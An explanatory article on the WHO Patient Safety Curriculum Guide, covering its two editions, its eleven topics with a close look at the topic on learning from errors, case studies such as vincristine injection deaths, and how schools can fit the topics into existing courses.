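# The WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide and its adoption across countries

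## Patient safety and the origins of the WHO guide

The WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide is a free manual for teaching future health workers how care can harm patients and how to prevent that harm. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, published the first edition in 2009 for medical schools. The second edition, published in 2011, added dentistry, midwifery, nursing and pharmacy. In both editions, Part A is a handbook for teachers and Part B contains eleven topics that a school can teach together or one at a time. WHO intended the guide for schools anywhere in the world, including those where nobody on the staff had studied patient safety.

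### Harm, error and the systems approach

WHO's fact sheet *Patient safety* (2023) defines patient safety as the absence of preventable harm to patients during health care and the reduction of the risk of unnecessary harm "to an acceptable minimum". The second part allows for the risk that all treatment carries.

An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. Some adverse events involve no error, such as a bad reaction to a drug that nobody could have known to avoid. Many errors also injure no one. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, health workers call it a near miss.

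When an error hurts someone, most people first ask who made it. Suppose a nurse goes to draw blood from a patient who will need a transfusion. She asks "Are you John Smith?", a different patient nods, and she writes Smith's name on the tube. The laboratory then matches blood to the wrong man, and Smith receives a type that his body attacks. On one view, the nurse was careless and the hospital should discipline her.

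An investigator who looks at the ward as well as the nurse may find that two men there had the same condition, that the man in the bed was too drowsy to follow the question, and that a colleague had interrupted the nurse halfway through. In the first edition of the guide, WHO (2009) lists all three as circumstances that make mix-ups more likely. It suggests that students ask "What is your name?", which a patient cannot answer by nodding. Punishing the nurse would leave the interruptions and the badly worded question in place for the next shift.

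This second view is the systems approach, which explains errors by the conditions in which people work, and not only by individual failings. WHO adds that hospitals should still deal with negligence and misconduct, but there is decent evidence that individual blame explains too little. In a survey of 1,050 hand surgeons that WHO cites, 21% reported that they had operated on the wrong site at least once in their careers, and an error that common is hard to blame on a few careless people. WHO's *Quality of care* (2001), a paper for the organisation's Executive Board, cites a study of hospitals in Utah and Colorado in which system failures accounted for 75% of adverse drug events. That figure covers only drugs, and it presumably depends on how the reviewers distinguished a person's lapse from the causes behind it.

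### The evidence that reached governments

Two official estimates brought patient safety to governments' attention around 2000. The US Institute of Medicine estimated in *To Err is Human* (1999) that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. In 2000, the United Kingdom's Department of Health estimated that adverse events occurred in about 10% of hospital admissions.

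For a decade, reviews of patient records had found adverse events at widely varying rates. WHO compared rates of 3.8% of admissions in New York State, 3.2% in Utah and Colorado, and 16.6% in Australia. Much of the gap came from differences in method. When researchers recalculated the Utah and Colorado rate using the Australian method, it rose to 5.4%, and the Australian rate fell to 10.6% under the American method. Nobody could therefore give a single reliable rate, but even the lowest of these figures means an adverse event in about one in thirty admissions. In 2002 WHO's member states adopted a resolution on patient safety at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting where they set the organisation's policy.

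### A subject that few schools could teach

Medical education moved more slowly. Researchers tested 693 medical trainees at several institutions and found that the trainees knew little about patient safety, whatever their grade or speciality, and could not judge the gaps in their own knowledge. Still, 45% of American medical graduates surveyed in 2004 called their training in quality assurance insufficient, according to a BMJ news article, *Putting safety on the curriculum* (2009). In 2007 the Association for Medical Education in Europe called for patient safety teaching from the first year of medical school, but there was no international guideline on what it should contain.

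Schools that wanted to teach patient safety had teachers who were experts in surgery, physiology or ethics, and the professional channels they used to keep up with those fields didn't cover the study of error. In *The WHO patient safety curriculum guide for medical schools*, Walton, Woodward and colleagues (2010) describe many medical educators as unfamiliar with the patient safety literature and unsure how to fit the subject into existing courses. Walton led the writing of the guide itself, so she had an interest in showing that it was needed, but the trainees' test results are consistent with this account. WHO observed that good clinicians often worked safely by habit, without being able to explain to a student what they were doing.

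Another obstacle was that most medical curricula were already full, so a new subject had to replace something or be fitted in alongside it. Some teachers also doubted that patient safety belonged in medicine. Its methods came from aviation and engineering, and to a sceptical consultant, talk of "systems" could sound like a matter for managers. Prevention is also harder to promote in a profession built around treating disease, because successful prevention leaves no cured patient to point to.

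Together, these obstacles made it unlikely that many schools would write a course on their own. A school without trained teachers would struggle to design a course, and without a course it would not train future teachers. Walton told the BMJ that universities "do not have a lot of capacity to develop a curriculum themselves". WHO therefore wrote the material centrally and attached a manual for training teachers.

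### Writing the 2009 edition

The World Alliance for Patient Safety, a WHO programme, sponsored the guide. A team from two Australian universities, Sydney and Monash, wrote the text under Merrilyn Walton, then director of patient safety at Sydney Medical School. They drew their topics largely from a 2005 Australian framework. An expert group with members from all six WHO regions advised them.

The group's job included checking that the material would suit different cultures. WHO accepted that some classroom activities would not suit every country, but it did not accept local custom as a reason to leave clinical behaviour unchanged. For example, junior doctors and nurses rarely speak up when they see a senior colleague about to make a mistake. WHO held that this was true to some degree in every country and had to change in all of them.

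WHO set nine aims for the edition. Four concerned students and courses: to prepare students for safe practice, to tell schools the key topics, to make safety a theme throughout the curriculum, and to supply a complete set of teaching material. WHO also wanted more teachers who could teach the subject, and a setting in which students could learn it without fear of humiliation. The three international aims were to start or strengthen patient safety teaching worldwide, to raise its profile, and to encourage researchers in different countries to study it together.

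The team finished its final draft in 2008, and WHO published the 254-page guide on 10 October 2009 (WHO, 2009). It came out before anyone knew how well it worked, while ten medical schools were still trying it in their classrooms. The results appeared almost two years later in *WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide for Medical Schools Evaluation Study* (Patey, Flin and colleagues, 2011), a WHO-funded study from the University of Aberdeen.

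Early reactions were mostly warm. The most useful reservation came from Tim Crocker-Buqué, who chaired the British Medical Association's committee of medical students. He told the BMJ that a global curriculum was bound to be unspecific, and that everything would depend on how each school fitted it into its existing teaching. A shared guide saves schools from writing their own material, but adapting it still takes considerable work, which falls on the same teachers who lacked the time and training to begin with.

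### From one profession to five

The project team thought a single curriculum for all the health professions would be ideal, but for practical reasons they chose to pilot the idea with medical students first. Sir Liam Donaldson, who chaired WHO's patient safety programme, wrote in his foreword to the 2009 edition that a version for nurses, pharmacists and others was already on the way.

Much of the guide is about teamwork, so there was a clear case for widening it beyond doctors. Leotsakos, Ardolino and colleagues (2014), in *Educating future leaders in patient safety*, count teaching the professions separately among the causes of the problem, because students who never learn together later work side by side without much practice in talking to one another. Several of them, including Agnès Leotsakos of WHO and Walton, had produced the new edition.

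Work on it began in January 2010, well before the Aberdeen evaluation had reported. A core group reviewed the 2009 text, rewrote sections for the four added professions and supplied case studies that involve more than one of them. Its members came from WHO's regions and from the international associations of dentists, doctors, midwives, nurses and pharmacists. More than 50 experts contributed, and WHO launched the result in October 2011. In an overview that it issued shortly beforehand, WHO (2011) stated five aims:

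1. to create and distribute teaching resources that prepare students for safe practice;
2. to provide a guide that teachers can easily adapt to local needs;
3. to help schools and universities build their own capacity to teach the subject;
4. to keep the guide sensitive to the cultures of all countries and usable in different education systems;
5. to raise awareness of patient safety teaching and win commitment to it.

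The 2011 edition keeps the nine aims of the first but replaces "medical students" with "health-care students". Neither list includes a target for harm to patients, so a school could meet every aim without anyone finding out whether its graduates injure fewer people. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, promised in her foreword that the guide's results would be "immediate and measurable", but she was referring to students' knowledge and skills.

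The widening was also uneven. In the new edition, the *Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* (2011), WHO admits that it could not find examples for every profession and asks each faculty to add its own literature, such as pharmacy articles and data for a pharmacy school. Traces of the medical original remain in a passage on flexibility, which still recommends fitting the topics into "the doctor–patient stream", advice of little use to a school of midwifery.

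### What WHO can and cannot do

WHO has no power to make any school use either edition. Under WHO's constitution, the World Health Assembly can adopt binding regulations in only a few fields, such as quarantine and the naming of diseases, and university teaching is not one of them. Universities decide what they teach, often within rules set by a national ministry or by an accrediting body, which certifies that a degree meets professional standards.

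WHO can publish, bring people together and advise governments. Its staff described this role from the start, proposing in the 2001 paper that WHO agree common definitions, gather evidence on how countries measure and prevent adverse events, support national programmes and set up a network of expert centres. None of this obliges anyone to act. The Global Patient Safety Action Plan 2021–2030, which the Assembly requested in 2019, is more ambitious, but it too gives governments and others a framework to act on only if they choose.

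In a November 2011 note on adaptation, WHO (2011) encourages universities to reproduce, change and translate the guide. A school that alters anything should remove the WHO logo and print a line acknowledging the source. This condition protects WHO's name. Teachers may start with one topic or use all eleven, and they need not follow any topic's outline.

This freedom makes the guide easy to adopt, since a dean or a single lecturer can start using it without negotiating with WHO. It also conflicts with the makers' view of the subject, since Leotsakos and colleagues present the topics as modules that a school can use individually but state that students need all of them to become safe clinicians. WHO can recommend the full set, but no rule prevents a school from teaching only two topics.

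## The eleven topics and how one is built

The topics that a school can choose from are based on the Australian Patient Safety Education Framework of 2005, which describes the knowledge, skills and behaviours that health workers need to keep patients safe. Walton's team used 16 of the framework's 22 topics, added infection control and rearranged the material into eleven topics.

### Choosing the content

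The framework's developers first searched books, reports, curricula and websites for activities that had made care safer. According to WHO, they sorted these into seven areas, such as communication, working safely and ethics, and split the areas into 22 topics. They searched again under each topic, listing everything a health worker might need to know or do, until they found nothing new. After removing duplicates and impractical items, they divided the rest into knowledge, skills and behaviours.

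The developers also assigned each item to one of four levels of responsibility. On involving patients in their care, for example, every health worker should give patients the information they need when they need it. Senior clinicians should also make it easier for their staff to involve patients, and the leaders of an organisation should plan for it. The developers interviewed individual health workers about every item that described performance, and circulated the whole document in the Australian health sector for comment.

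This method thoroughly collected what specialists already thought important, so a serious omission is unlikely. It provides weaker evidence that teaching these things makes care safer, because the developers looked for activities that had helped patients, and a student can hear about an activity in a lecture without ever doing it. Walton was also first author on a 2006 article about how the framework was developed, so she was partly choosing from her own earlier work.

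The 2009 edition left out six of the 22 topics. The team assumed that medical schools already taught consent, evidence-based practice, and how to learn and teach at work. They dropped information technology because some universities and hospitals had far less of it than others. The sixth was continuity of care, or keeping treatment consistent as a patient moves between staff and services. WHO marks it as "not directly covered" and gives no reason. The assumption about consent seems inconsistent with an example in Part B, in which a student has to get a patient's consent for an operation the student has never heard of.

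WHO says it included infection control partly for consistency with the global campaign it was running on the subject, and partly because of the number of patients who suffer infections.

The 16 topics from the framework do not correspond one-to-one with the other ten. Seven of them, including complaints, fatigue and fitness to work, are at least partly covered in the one topic on clinical risk. Quality improvement has its own topic, although WHO links it to only one part of the framework, on recognising, reporting and managing adverse events. The team evidently thought the subject deserved more coverage than the framework gave it.

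Experts in Canada drew up a different list at about the same time. The Canadian Patient Safety Institute's 2009 framework, which WHO reproduces in the 2011 edition, has six areas: safety culture, teamwork, communication, managing risk, human and environmental factors, and responding to adverse events. All six are general abilities rather than particular clinical tasks such as surgery. The Australian and Canadian lists agree closely on the general ideas, so the guide's choice of general topics is probably better supported than its choice of clinical ones.

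### What the topics teach

The first eight topics cover ideas that apply in any part of health care:

1. What is patient safety? The scale and cost of harm, and why complex care goes wrong even when nobody intends it.
2. Human factors. How people perform with particular tools, tasks and surroundings, and how better design makes errors less likely.
3. Systems and complexity. Why one careful clinician cannot make care safe alone, since each patient depends on many people and services.
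4. Teamwork. How different professions, and the patient, share information and decisions.
5. Learning from errors. The types of error, the conditions that produce them and the ways to investigate them.
6. Clinical risk. How to spot, report and reduce hazards, including those that come to light through complaints.
7. Quality improvement. How to measure a step in care, change it and test whether the change helped.
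8. Engaging patients and carers. How patients can help to prevent harm, and how to talk to them honestly when it happens.

The other three apply these ideas to clinical tasks:

9. Infection control. How infections spread in health care and what staff can do to stop them.
10. Invasive procedures. The checks that match the right patient to the right operation on the right part of the body.
11. Medication safety. The errors that staff make in ordering, dispensing and giving drugs.

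There was a reasonable case for giving these three tasks their own topics. WHO reports that patients who have surgery or another invasive procedure account for about 40% of hospital-acquired infections, and that about 1% of people admitted to hospital suffer an adverse event from how staff give them medicines.

WHO shows how the topics fit together by following one problem, poor hand-washing, through all eleven. Staff know that infections kill (topic 1), but they forget to wash (topic 2) or have too many patients to find the time (topic 3). A ward runs out of alcohol rub because a clerk forgot to order it, and everyone complains instead of telling the person who could get more (topic 4). A surgeon leaves the operating theatre to answer his phone, then returns and continues in the same gloves, and his patient's wound becomes infected (topic 5).

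The patient writes a letter of complaint, possibly the tenth that month (topic 6). The hospital measures infections in that theatre (topic 7) and has to be honest with patients once the press takes an interest (topic 8). It reminds staff of the precautions (topic 9) and reviews its surgery (topic 10). The review finds that giving antibiotics in advance would prevent some infections, but staff need a full record of each patient's other medicines to do this (topic 11).

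The story is a bit contrived, but it gives a good reason not to teach infection control on its own. Most of the people in it already know they should wash their hands. WHO notes that telling them to try harder will change nothing, and the reasons they don't wash belong to topics 2, 3 and 4.

### Inside the topic on error

Topic 5 takes up ten pages of the 2009 edition. It opens with a list of keywords and a single learning objective, which is to understand the nature of error and how health care can learn from it. The requirements for students follow, divided into knowledge and performance. For knowledge, WHO expects students to explain the terms error, violation, near miss and hindsight bias. For performance, they should know the ways to learn from errors (though this is really a knowledge requirement), take part in analysing an adverse event and practise strategies for reducing errors.

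The main text explains what students need in order to meet these requirements. WHO defines an error as doing the wrong thing when trying to do the right thing, and takes its classification from the British psychologist James Reason. He separates errors in carrying out a plan (slips and lapses) from errors in the plan itself (mistakes). A violation is a deliberate departure from the rules.

| Type | What happens | Example |
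|---|---|---|
| Slip | An action goes wrong in a way that others can see | Pressing the wrong button on a machine |
| Lapse | Memory fails | Forgetting to give a drug |
| Rule-based mistake | The clinician applies the wrong rule | Treating a patient for the wrong diagnosis |
| Knowledge-based mistake | The clinician takes the wrong course in an unfamiliar situation | Misjudging a condition never seen before |
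| Violation | The clinician deliberately departs from a rule or standard | Routinely ignoring the rules on infection |

The types of error matter because they need different remedies. A checklist can help a nurse who forgets a drug, but not a doctor who is following the wrong checklist because of a wrong diagnosis.

Violations are the hardest type to fit into a systems approach. In the hand-washing story, WHO suggests that the whole surgical team had been breaking the infection rules for some time, because nobody had shown them data on infections and they thought the risk was small. WHO concludes that blaming the surgeon would achieve nothing. This conclusion is persuasive for a team without data, but less so for a surgeon who has seen the figures and still keeps his gloves on. The topic gives no clear test for distinguishing these cases, although students will meet both.

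The definition of error does not depend on what happens to the patient. But people who know that a patient died tend to judge the treatment more harshly than they would have beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. WHO wants students to recognise this bias because it makes staff afraid to report what they did.

The topic then covers five situations in which students are likely to make errors: an unfamiliar task, inexperience, lack of time, inadequate checking and poor procedures. Personal factors include fatigue, stress, hunger, illness and reluctance to ask for help. On fatigue, WHO cites a 2004 study by Landrigan and colleagues, which found that interns in a Boston hospital made substantially more serious errors when they often worked shifts of 24 hours or more. WHO gives students two mnemonics for checking their own state, the shorter of which is HALT (hungry, angry, late or tired).

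Much of this advice is about what one person can do: eat, sleep, prepare and ask questions. That fits slightly awkwardly with the topic's argument against explaining errors by individual failings, but students can't redesign a ward or change the rota. For those who can, WHO adds five principles: relying less on memory, simplifying processes, standardising common ones, using checklists routinely and depending less on people staying alert.

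The topic covers two methods for learning from errors. Incident reporting collects information about anything that harmed or could have harmed a patient. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed the second method, root cause analysis, for the most serious cases. A team of people from several professions who know the work involved keep asking what happened and why until they find the conditions that led to the event, and then they propose changes.

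The rest of Topic 5 is for the teacher. WHO supplies two case studies and suggests simulations, small-group discussions and journals in which students record errors they have seen. A school could invite a respected senior doctor to talk about their own mistakes, or send students to watch a root cause analysis in a hospital. Teachers can assess students with multiple-choice questions, essays, case discussions or self-assessment. The topic has no ready-made questions, but an appendix to the guide has examples of the different formats. The only guidance on judging whether the session worked is one sentence advising teachers to review it.

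Numbers in the margin, up to 27 in this topic, link the text to slides. The slides are also available separately as WHO's *Topic 05* (2010), so a lecturer can use them without the rest of the guide. This is convenient but risky, because a tired teacher with a set of slides will probably give a lecture, and WHO warns in the same topic that lectures are not usually the best way to teach patient safety.

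Topic 5 also relies on other topics, even though the guide is modular. WHO refers readers to Topic 3 for the difference between blaming a person and examining a system. Strategies for avoiding personal error are in Topic 2, incident monitoring is in Topic 6, and more on root cause analysis is in Topic 7. A school can teach Topic 5 alone, but the teacher will need to read at least these four as well.

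### One case in class

WHO designed each topic for a session of 60 to 90 minutes and left teachers to divide up the time. Showing all 27 slides in an hour would allow just over two minutes for each and leave no time for discussion. WHO suggests opening with a case. The longer of the two cases in Topic 5 concerns vincristine, a cancer drug that doctors must inject only into a vein because it can kill if injected into the spine.

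In October 2005 a hospital in Spain was treating a 58-year-old woman for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Staff prepared her vincristine in a 20 ml syringe and sent it to her room in a package with two other drugs, without marking how to give any of them. Her specialist was busy and asked another doctor to help. He had not done a spinal injection recently, and the nurse assisting him did not know the procedure. Somebody handed him the vincristine, and he had injected about 2 ml into her spine before he noticed the size of the syringe and stopped. She died about 100 days later.

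A class built from WHO's suggested activities might start with small groups of students listing the possible errors and the factors behind each. They would probably call the injection a slip, since the doctor meant to give a different drug. Sending out the syringe without instructions could be a lapse, or a mistake if whoever prepared it thought instructions were unnecessary. Students can't tell which from the case, so they have to work out what an investigator would need to ask. They should also find at least four of the five risky situations: an unfamiliar task, a shortage of time, inadequate checking and poor procedures.

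The teacher could then turn to the other deaths in the case study. In the United States, someone delivered a syringe meant for another patient to a young man's bedside, and a doctor injected it, thinking it was a different drug. In Australia, a doctor in a darkened room read a label that was incomplete and in small print, and nobody noticed the mistake for five days. A woman of 21 died in Hong Kong in 2007. WHO counts 55 reports of this accident since 1968, despite repeated warnings and strict rules on labelling.

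That number is the most useful teaching detail in the case, because students who propose a larger warning label would have to explain why the earlier labels failed. WHO's instruction is to give vincristine only from a small infusion bag. This precaution depends less on people staying alert, because a bag on a drip is hard to confuse with a syringe for a spinal injection, even when the doctor is rushed or new to the job.

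All this would easily fill 90 minutes. WHO also recommends assessing students with a mock root cause analysis, but that would probably need a second session.

In the other case in Topic 5, a nurse mentioned at the end of a team briefing before an operation that the patient was still wearing a contact lens. The anaesthetist said that the patient could not have an anaesthetic with it in, and a junior surgeon helped him take it out. The team had already made one error by sedating him with the lens in place, but the nurse's remark prevented another.

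### What changed for five professions

The eleven subjects stayed the same in the 2011 edition, though several titles changed. "Understanding and learning from errors" became "Learning from errors to prevent harm", and the introduction to quality improvement became "Using quality-improvement methods to improve care".

WHO now lists all 22 topics in the Australian framework as covered, including the six that the first edition left out, although the accompanying text still gives the total as 16. It places consent under engaging patients and information technology under human factors. Some of the added coverage looks like relabelling, since WHO describes learning and teaching at work as only "indirectly covered".

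Many of the changes replace doctors with staff in general. Both editions include a table of awkward situations, each with an "old way" and a "new way" for a student to respond. The first edition describes a doctor who goes from one patient to the next without cleaning his hands, and the second changes him to a "senior health practitioner". A senior doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy becomes a senior nurse who is about to give it. Both editions advise the student to raise the concern at once.

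Elsewhere the rewriting changed the meaning. In 2009, WHO described junior staff keeping quiet in front of senior staff as universal. The rewritten version says instead that nurses, pharmacists and junior doctors "are now encouraged to speak up", and WHO still calls this universal. Such silence may well be common everywhere, but it is much harder to believe that hospitals everywhere encourage staff to speak up.

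The largest addition is a story in each topic told from the patient's side, most under invented names. Topic 1 opens with the story of Caroline Anderson, a 37-year-old Australian woman who had an epidural, an anaesthetic injection near the spine, when she gave birth by caesarean in April 2001. She repeatedly complained of back pain, which one doctor attributed to a muscle and another to a joint. She died in May of an infection that had spread from an abscess in her spine to her brain. The coroner found that her doctors could and should have diagnosed it earlier.

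The opening is powerful, and it shows how much the guide still focused on doctors. The story features six doctors, labelled A to F, but no midwife, nurse or pharmacist, even though it begins with a birth and one of the doctors sends the patient home with three drugs.

WHO revised Topic 5 more thoroughly. It added slips, lapses and mistakes to the terms that students must understand, and replaced the misplaced performance requirement with a practical one, identifying the situations and personal factors that raise the risk of error. The examples now include a pharmacist who has no time to explain a medicine and a midwife who does not properly describe the stages of labour. The passage on fatigue covers nurses' 12-hour shifts and compulsory overtime as well as doctors' hours. WHO also added inadequate information to the list of risky situations, with advice on keeping records legible and up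 to date.

### The poor fit with dentistry

Dentistry was probably the hardest of the four added professions to accommodate. Nurses, midwives and many pharmacists work in hospitals alongside doctors, so examples from a ward make sense to them, but most dentists work in small practices with no wards, night shifts or operating theatres.

The Australian framework's developers interviewed dentists, among other health workers, and the FDI World Dental Federation helped produce the 2011 edition of the guide. In a foreword, the federation's president, Roberto Vianna, praised the edition for bringing dentistry together with the other health professions. He was right about the general ideas, since dentists are as prone to slips and hindsight bias as surgeons are.

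WHO chose a dental case to open Topic 5. A three-year-old boy on his first visit to the dentist had his teeth cleaned, and the hygienist then spread fluoride gel over them. According to his mother, the hygienist was busy talking and gave him a cup of water without telling him to rinse and spit, so he drank it. He began to vomit. The dentist told his mother that the treatment had been routine. They waited two and a half hours in a children's clinic in the same building, where he fell into a coma, and then more than an hour at a hospital, where he died.

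The dental part of this case ends early, and the longest delays happen in the clinic and the hospital. The county toxicologist found that the boy had swallowed 40 ml of fluoride solution, about three times a fatal amount. The case does not explain how he could have swallowed so much after a hygienist swabbed gel onto his teeth, and dental students would surely ask about this.

After this opening, the topic mostly returns to hospital life. The main evidence on fatigue still comes from interns in intensive care. WHO advises medical, dental and midwifery students to get to know the pharmacists and nurses who routinely check drugs, but a dental practice may have neither. The table of awkward situations still includes ward rounds, a surgeon who won't join the checks before an operation and a colleague who has been at work for 36 hours, and the hand-washing story involves an operating theatre.

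Some of the adaptations change only a word or two. A tutorial "at the bedside", for example, became one at the "bedside/chairside or clinic". Another box now has nursing in its title, but its examples still come from obstetrics, surgery and ethics, which WHO describes as disciplines in medicine. A dental teacher could use most of the general topics unchanged, but would have to find many of the cases elsewhere. Pulling out the wrong tooth, for instance, is the dental equivalent of operating on the wrong site.

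## How schools fit the topics into existing courses

In Part A of the guide, WHO sets out a procedure for schools to follow. A school first surveys what it already teaches and looks for gaps. It then chooses topics, finds places for them in the timetable, prepares its teachers, adapts the cases (for example, by finding one about the wrong tooth for dental students) and decides how to assess students. WHO assumes that the timetable is full, so most of its advice is about working patient safety into subjects that students already take.

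### Surveying what students already learn

The school first decides what its graduates should know and be able to do, which it can take from the learning outcomes in Part B. It then reviews its existing courses to see how much of this they already cover. WHO puts this step before any new teaching because students may already be learning some patient safety that nobody has written down. For example, a ward nurse may show them how to check a patient's identity without the medical school knowing.

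The University of Sydney's medical school developed a template for the survey. Each session has a row, with columns for the year, the existing content, the potential for patient safety learning, and the methods of teaching and assessment. The sample row lists a first-year ethics lecture on respecting patients' autonomy, honesty after an adverse event as a topic the lecturer could add, and the ethics essay or exam as a place the school could test it.

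The survey needs someone who can recognise patient safety topics taught under other names, and many schools have few such people. The surveyor also has to ask students and clinical staff what happens on the wards, because course outlines are not enough. Schools also differ widely in how much patient safety they already teach. *Field Test of the World Health Organization Multi-Professional Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* (Farley, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) followed 12 schools that taught from the 2011 edition. The share of students who said they had already taken a patient safety course was 1.8% at one school and 73.7% at another. A plan that suited the first school would probably have repeated much of what the second was already teaching.

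### Choosing topics and getting agreement

Most schools will find more gaps than they can fill. WHO advises them to compromise and start with something, because staff could debate the ideal content for a long time. It also suggests piloting one new topic first. A pilot can expose practical problems, and it gives doubtful colleagues time to get used to the idea.

WHO wants the organiser to find willing teachers before anyone settles the timetable. The organiser could survey everyone who teaches students, run a focus group, meet people individually or put an article in the faculty newsletter. WHO also recommends a round table with no expert in charge, and half-day or full-day seminars on what patient safety is and how to teach it. These activities take time from people who may not yet think the subject is worth it.

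Farley and colleagues found that schools chose topics based on what their students needed, what the students were already learning and what the school could teach. Choosing topics by what the school can teach can leave the largest gap in a curriculum unfilled. None of the 12 schools taught Topic 7, on quality improvement, and one said its staff did not know enough about it.

WHO suggests bringing in teachers from other departments, such as engineers for human factors and pharmacists for medication safety. This is sensible for a large university, but a small nursing college may have no engineers on its staff.

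### Finding a place in the timetable

Where a topic fits best depends on how the degree is organised. In a traditional curriculum, students learn basic science first and clinical subjects later. For these degrees, WHO recommends teaching the general ideas of patient safety early, in subjects such as ethics or public health, and the practical skills once students have met patients. An integrated curriculum combines science and clinical work from the first year, so patient safety can be taught throughout the degree. In either case, students are more likely to change how they work if they can use a skill soon after learning it.

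WHO offers four layouts:

1. A separate course in the final years of a traditional degree.
2. A separate course spread over all four years of an integrated degree. It starts with Topic 1 and ends with clinical risk, engaging patients and medication safety.
3. Whole sessions on patient safety inside existing subjects. The sample timetable has one case, one clinical skills activity and one lecture each year.
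4. Small amounts of patient safety inside sessions that are mainly about something else. The sample timetable has two cases, six skills activities and one lecture each year.

The captions confusingly describe all four layouts as "stand-alone", though only the first two are separate courses. Over four years, the third layout has 12 sessions to organise and the fourth has 36.

The fourth layout can require little new material. WHO gives the example of Jeremy, a 15-year-old who arrives at a clinic with swollen lips, a rash and noisy breathing. In the basic version, students must work out what is wrong with him. A second version adds one paragraph, in which his father explains that Jeremy once reacted this way to penicillin and that a doctor prescribed him amoxicillin that morning. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. Students still have to recognise an allergic reaction, but they also have to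 ask how a boy with a known allergy was given the drug.

Small additions also work in practical classes. When students learn to put a drip into a vein, their teacher can include sterile technique, needle disposal and practice in asking for consent.

WHO says that human factors may be difficult to fit into any existing subject and suggests teaching it separately, with a lecture by an engineer or psychologist followed by small-group discussion. For other topics, the organiser has to persuade each subject's leader to give up some teaching time.

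Teachers who use WHO's list of safety points for practical procedures should check its topic numbers. For sterile precautions, the list refers readers to Topic 11, which covers medication, instead of Topic 9, which covers infection control.

### Preparing the teachers

After a school assigns the topics to existing courses, the teachers of those courses have to learn the new material. WHO recommends workshops or lectures for these teachers, guest speakers, and tutor notes that state the patient safety objectives of each session. A school that spreads the topics across more subjects has to train more teachers.

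Clinical teachers also have to look at their own habits. A student may learn in class to ask patients "What is your name?" and then see a senior nurse rush through the question, or hear a consultant humiliate someone for a mistake. WHO notes that students copy the people they work with, and that clinicians can teach a lot by working safely in front of them. A consultant can learn about the systems approach in a half-day seminar, but the seminar is much less likely to change how he behaves on a ward round.

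Farley and colleagues report that teachers at many of the schools in the field test knew little about patient safety and might need more training than the schools had expected. Most schools said that Part A helped their staff develop the necessary knowledge and skills, but thought that reaching the standard they wanted would take several years. A school that plans only one workshop before the first class is therefore probably planning too little training.

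### Replacing the cases

WHO tells teachers to change its cases to match local conditions. A teacher can move a case from a city hospital to a rural clinic, replace a type of health worker that the area doesn't have, or add relatives at the bedside. A case in which a pharmacist catches the error will not help students much if local patients have no pharmacy.

To write a new case, the teacher starts with the topic's learning objectives and lists the activities they involve. The teacher then asks nurses, doctors and other staff for real events and builds a realistic story around those activities. A colleague should read the case to check that it makes sense and fits the topic. WHO also suggests choosing situations that students might soon face. For a class on speaking up, a case about a student challenging a surgeon is better than one about a surgeon challenging the hospital's managers.

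Local events are hard to collect because staff who expect blame have good reason not to describe their mistakes to a lecturer. In a small hospital, a case that everyone remembers may also be hard to disguise. WHO advises teachers to remove identifying details from local examples, but it gives this advice in Topic 1, not in the instructions for writing cases. A teacher could begin with a near miss or a case in which the staff did well, since people are usually more willing to discuss those.

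### Assessing students

WHO's assessment advice uses a model by the American educationist George Miller, who divided a student's performance into four levels: knows, knows how, shows how and does. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and can cover many topics. But they mostly test the first level, so a student could list the features of a good team and still work poorly in one.

Schools can test the third level with an objective structured clinical examination, in which students move between short simulated tasks while examiners watch. One task might be to tell an actor playing a patient that staff have given the wrong drug. WHO advises schools to avoid essays unless markers have time to give proper feedback, because essays take a long time to mark and get inconsistent scores.

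WHO observes that arranging for students to carry out safety tasks is often harder than designing the assessment. Sydney's medical school handles this by giving much of the work to the students, who carry out set activities during hospital placements in their final two years. For the topic on systems, a student follows one patient from arrival to discharge and fills in a one-page form with three observations and three lessons. Students later discuss their forms in a small group, and the tutor signs off the forms.

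WHO doesn't make clear how much should depend on this exercise. It first calls the exercise formative, meaning that it is for feedback, and on the next page calls it summative, meaning that students must complete it to progress. It also says that no student should have to leave a course for failing patient safety unless the failure is "egregious and intentionally dangerous". This is meant to keep students honest about their weaknesses, but busy students may also conclude that they can neglect the subject.

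It is better to include patient safety in exams that students already have to pass, as WHO also recommends. For example, the marking sheet for taking blood can have a line for whether the student checked the patient's name. This avoids a separate safety exam, which WHO thinks would encourage students to see safety as an extra.

Finally, the school should evaluate the teaching, using questionnaires, interviews or classroom observation. WHO warns that schools too often ignore the results, and advises sharing them with teachers as well as administrators.

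### A worked timetable

Suppose a medical school with 120 students in each year runs a traditional five-year degree, with two years of basic science and three of clinical subjects. The school wants to start with four topics, so it chooses the four for which WHO names existing subjects that could include them.

The school, years and hours in this table are illustrative. The host subjects, teaching methods and types of assessment come from WHO's suggestions, but the selection is also illustrative.

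| Year (illustration) | Topic | Host subject | Teaching method | Hours (illustration) | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1. What is patient safety? | Ethics | Lecture based on a case, then discussion | 1.5 | Multiple-choice questions in the ethics exam |
| 3 | 9. Infection control | Procedural skills | Practice in putting in a drip, with sterile technique | 1.5 | Practical exam on hand hygiene and sterile technique |
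| 4 | 11. Medication safety | Therapeutics | Lecture, workshop and case discussion | 2.5 | Multiple-choice questions and a practical exam on prescribing |
| 5 | 4. Teamwork | Emergency and disaster training | Simulated emergency, then a debriefing | 1.5 | Portfolio entry, with feedback from the tutor |

In the first year, the lecturer could speak for 45 minutes, which WHO considers about as long as students can concentrate, and then allow 45 minutes for discussion. The lecturer could use the story of Caroline Anderson or a similar local case. These students have no patients yet, so it is reasonable to test only their knowledge.

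Infection control fits better in procedural skills than in microbiology, which WHO also lists as an option, because students start treating patients soon afterwards. Microbiology comes in the second year of this degree, so students might wait months before using what they had learnt.

For medication safety, the school copies a combination that WHO suggests for the fourth year of a degree: a lecture in therapeutics, a workshop on giving drugs safely and a discussion of a case with several causes. Jeremy's allergy would suit the discussion. The lecture takes 45 minutes, the workshop an hour and the discussion 45 minutes, for a total of 150 minutes. WHO allows 60 to 90 minutes for a topic.

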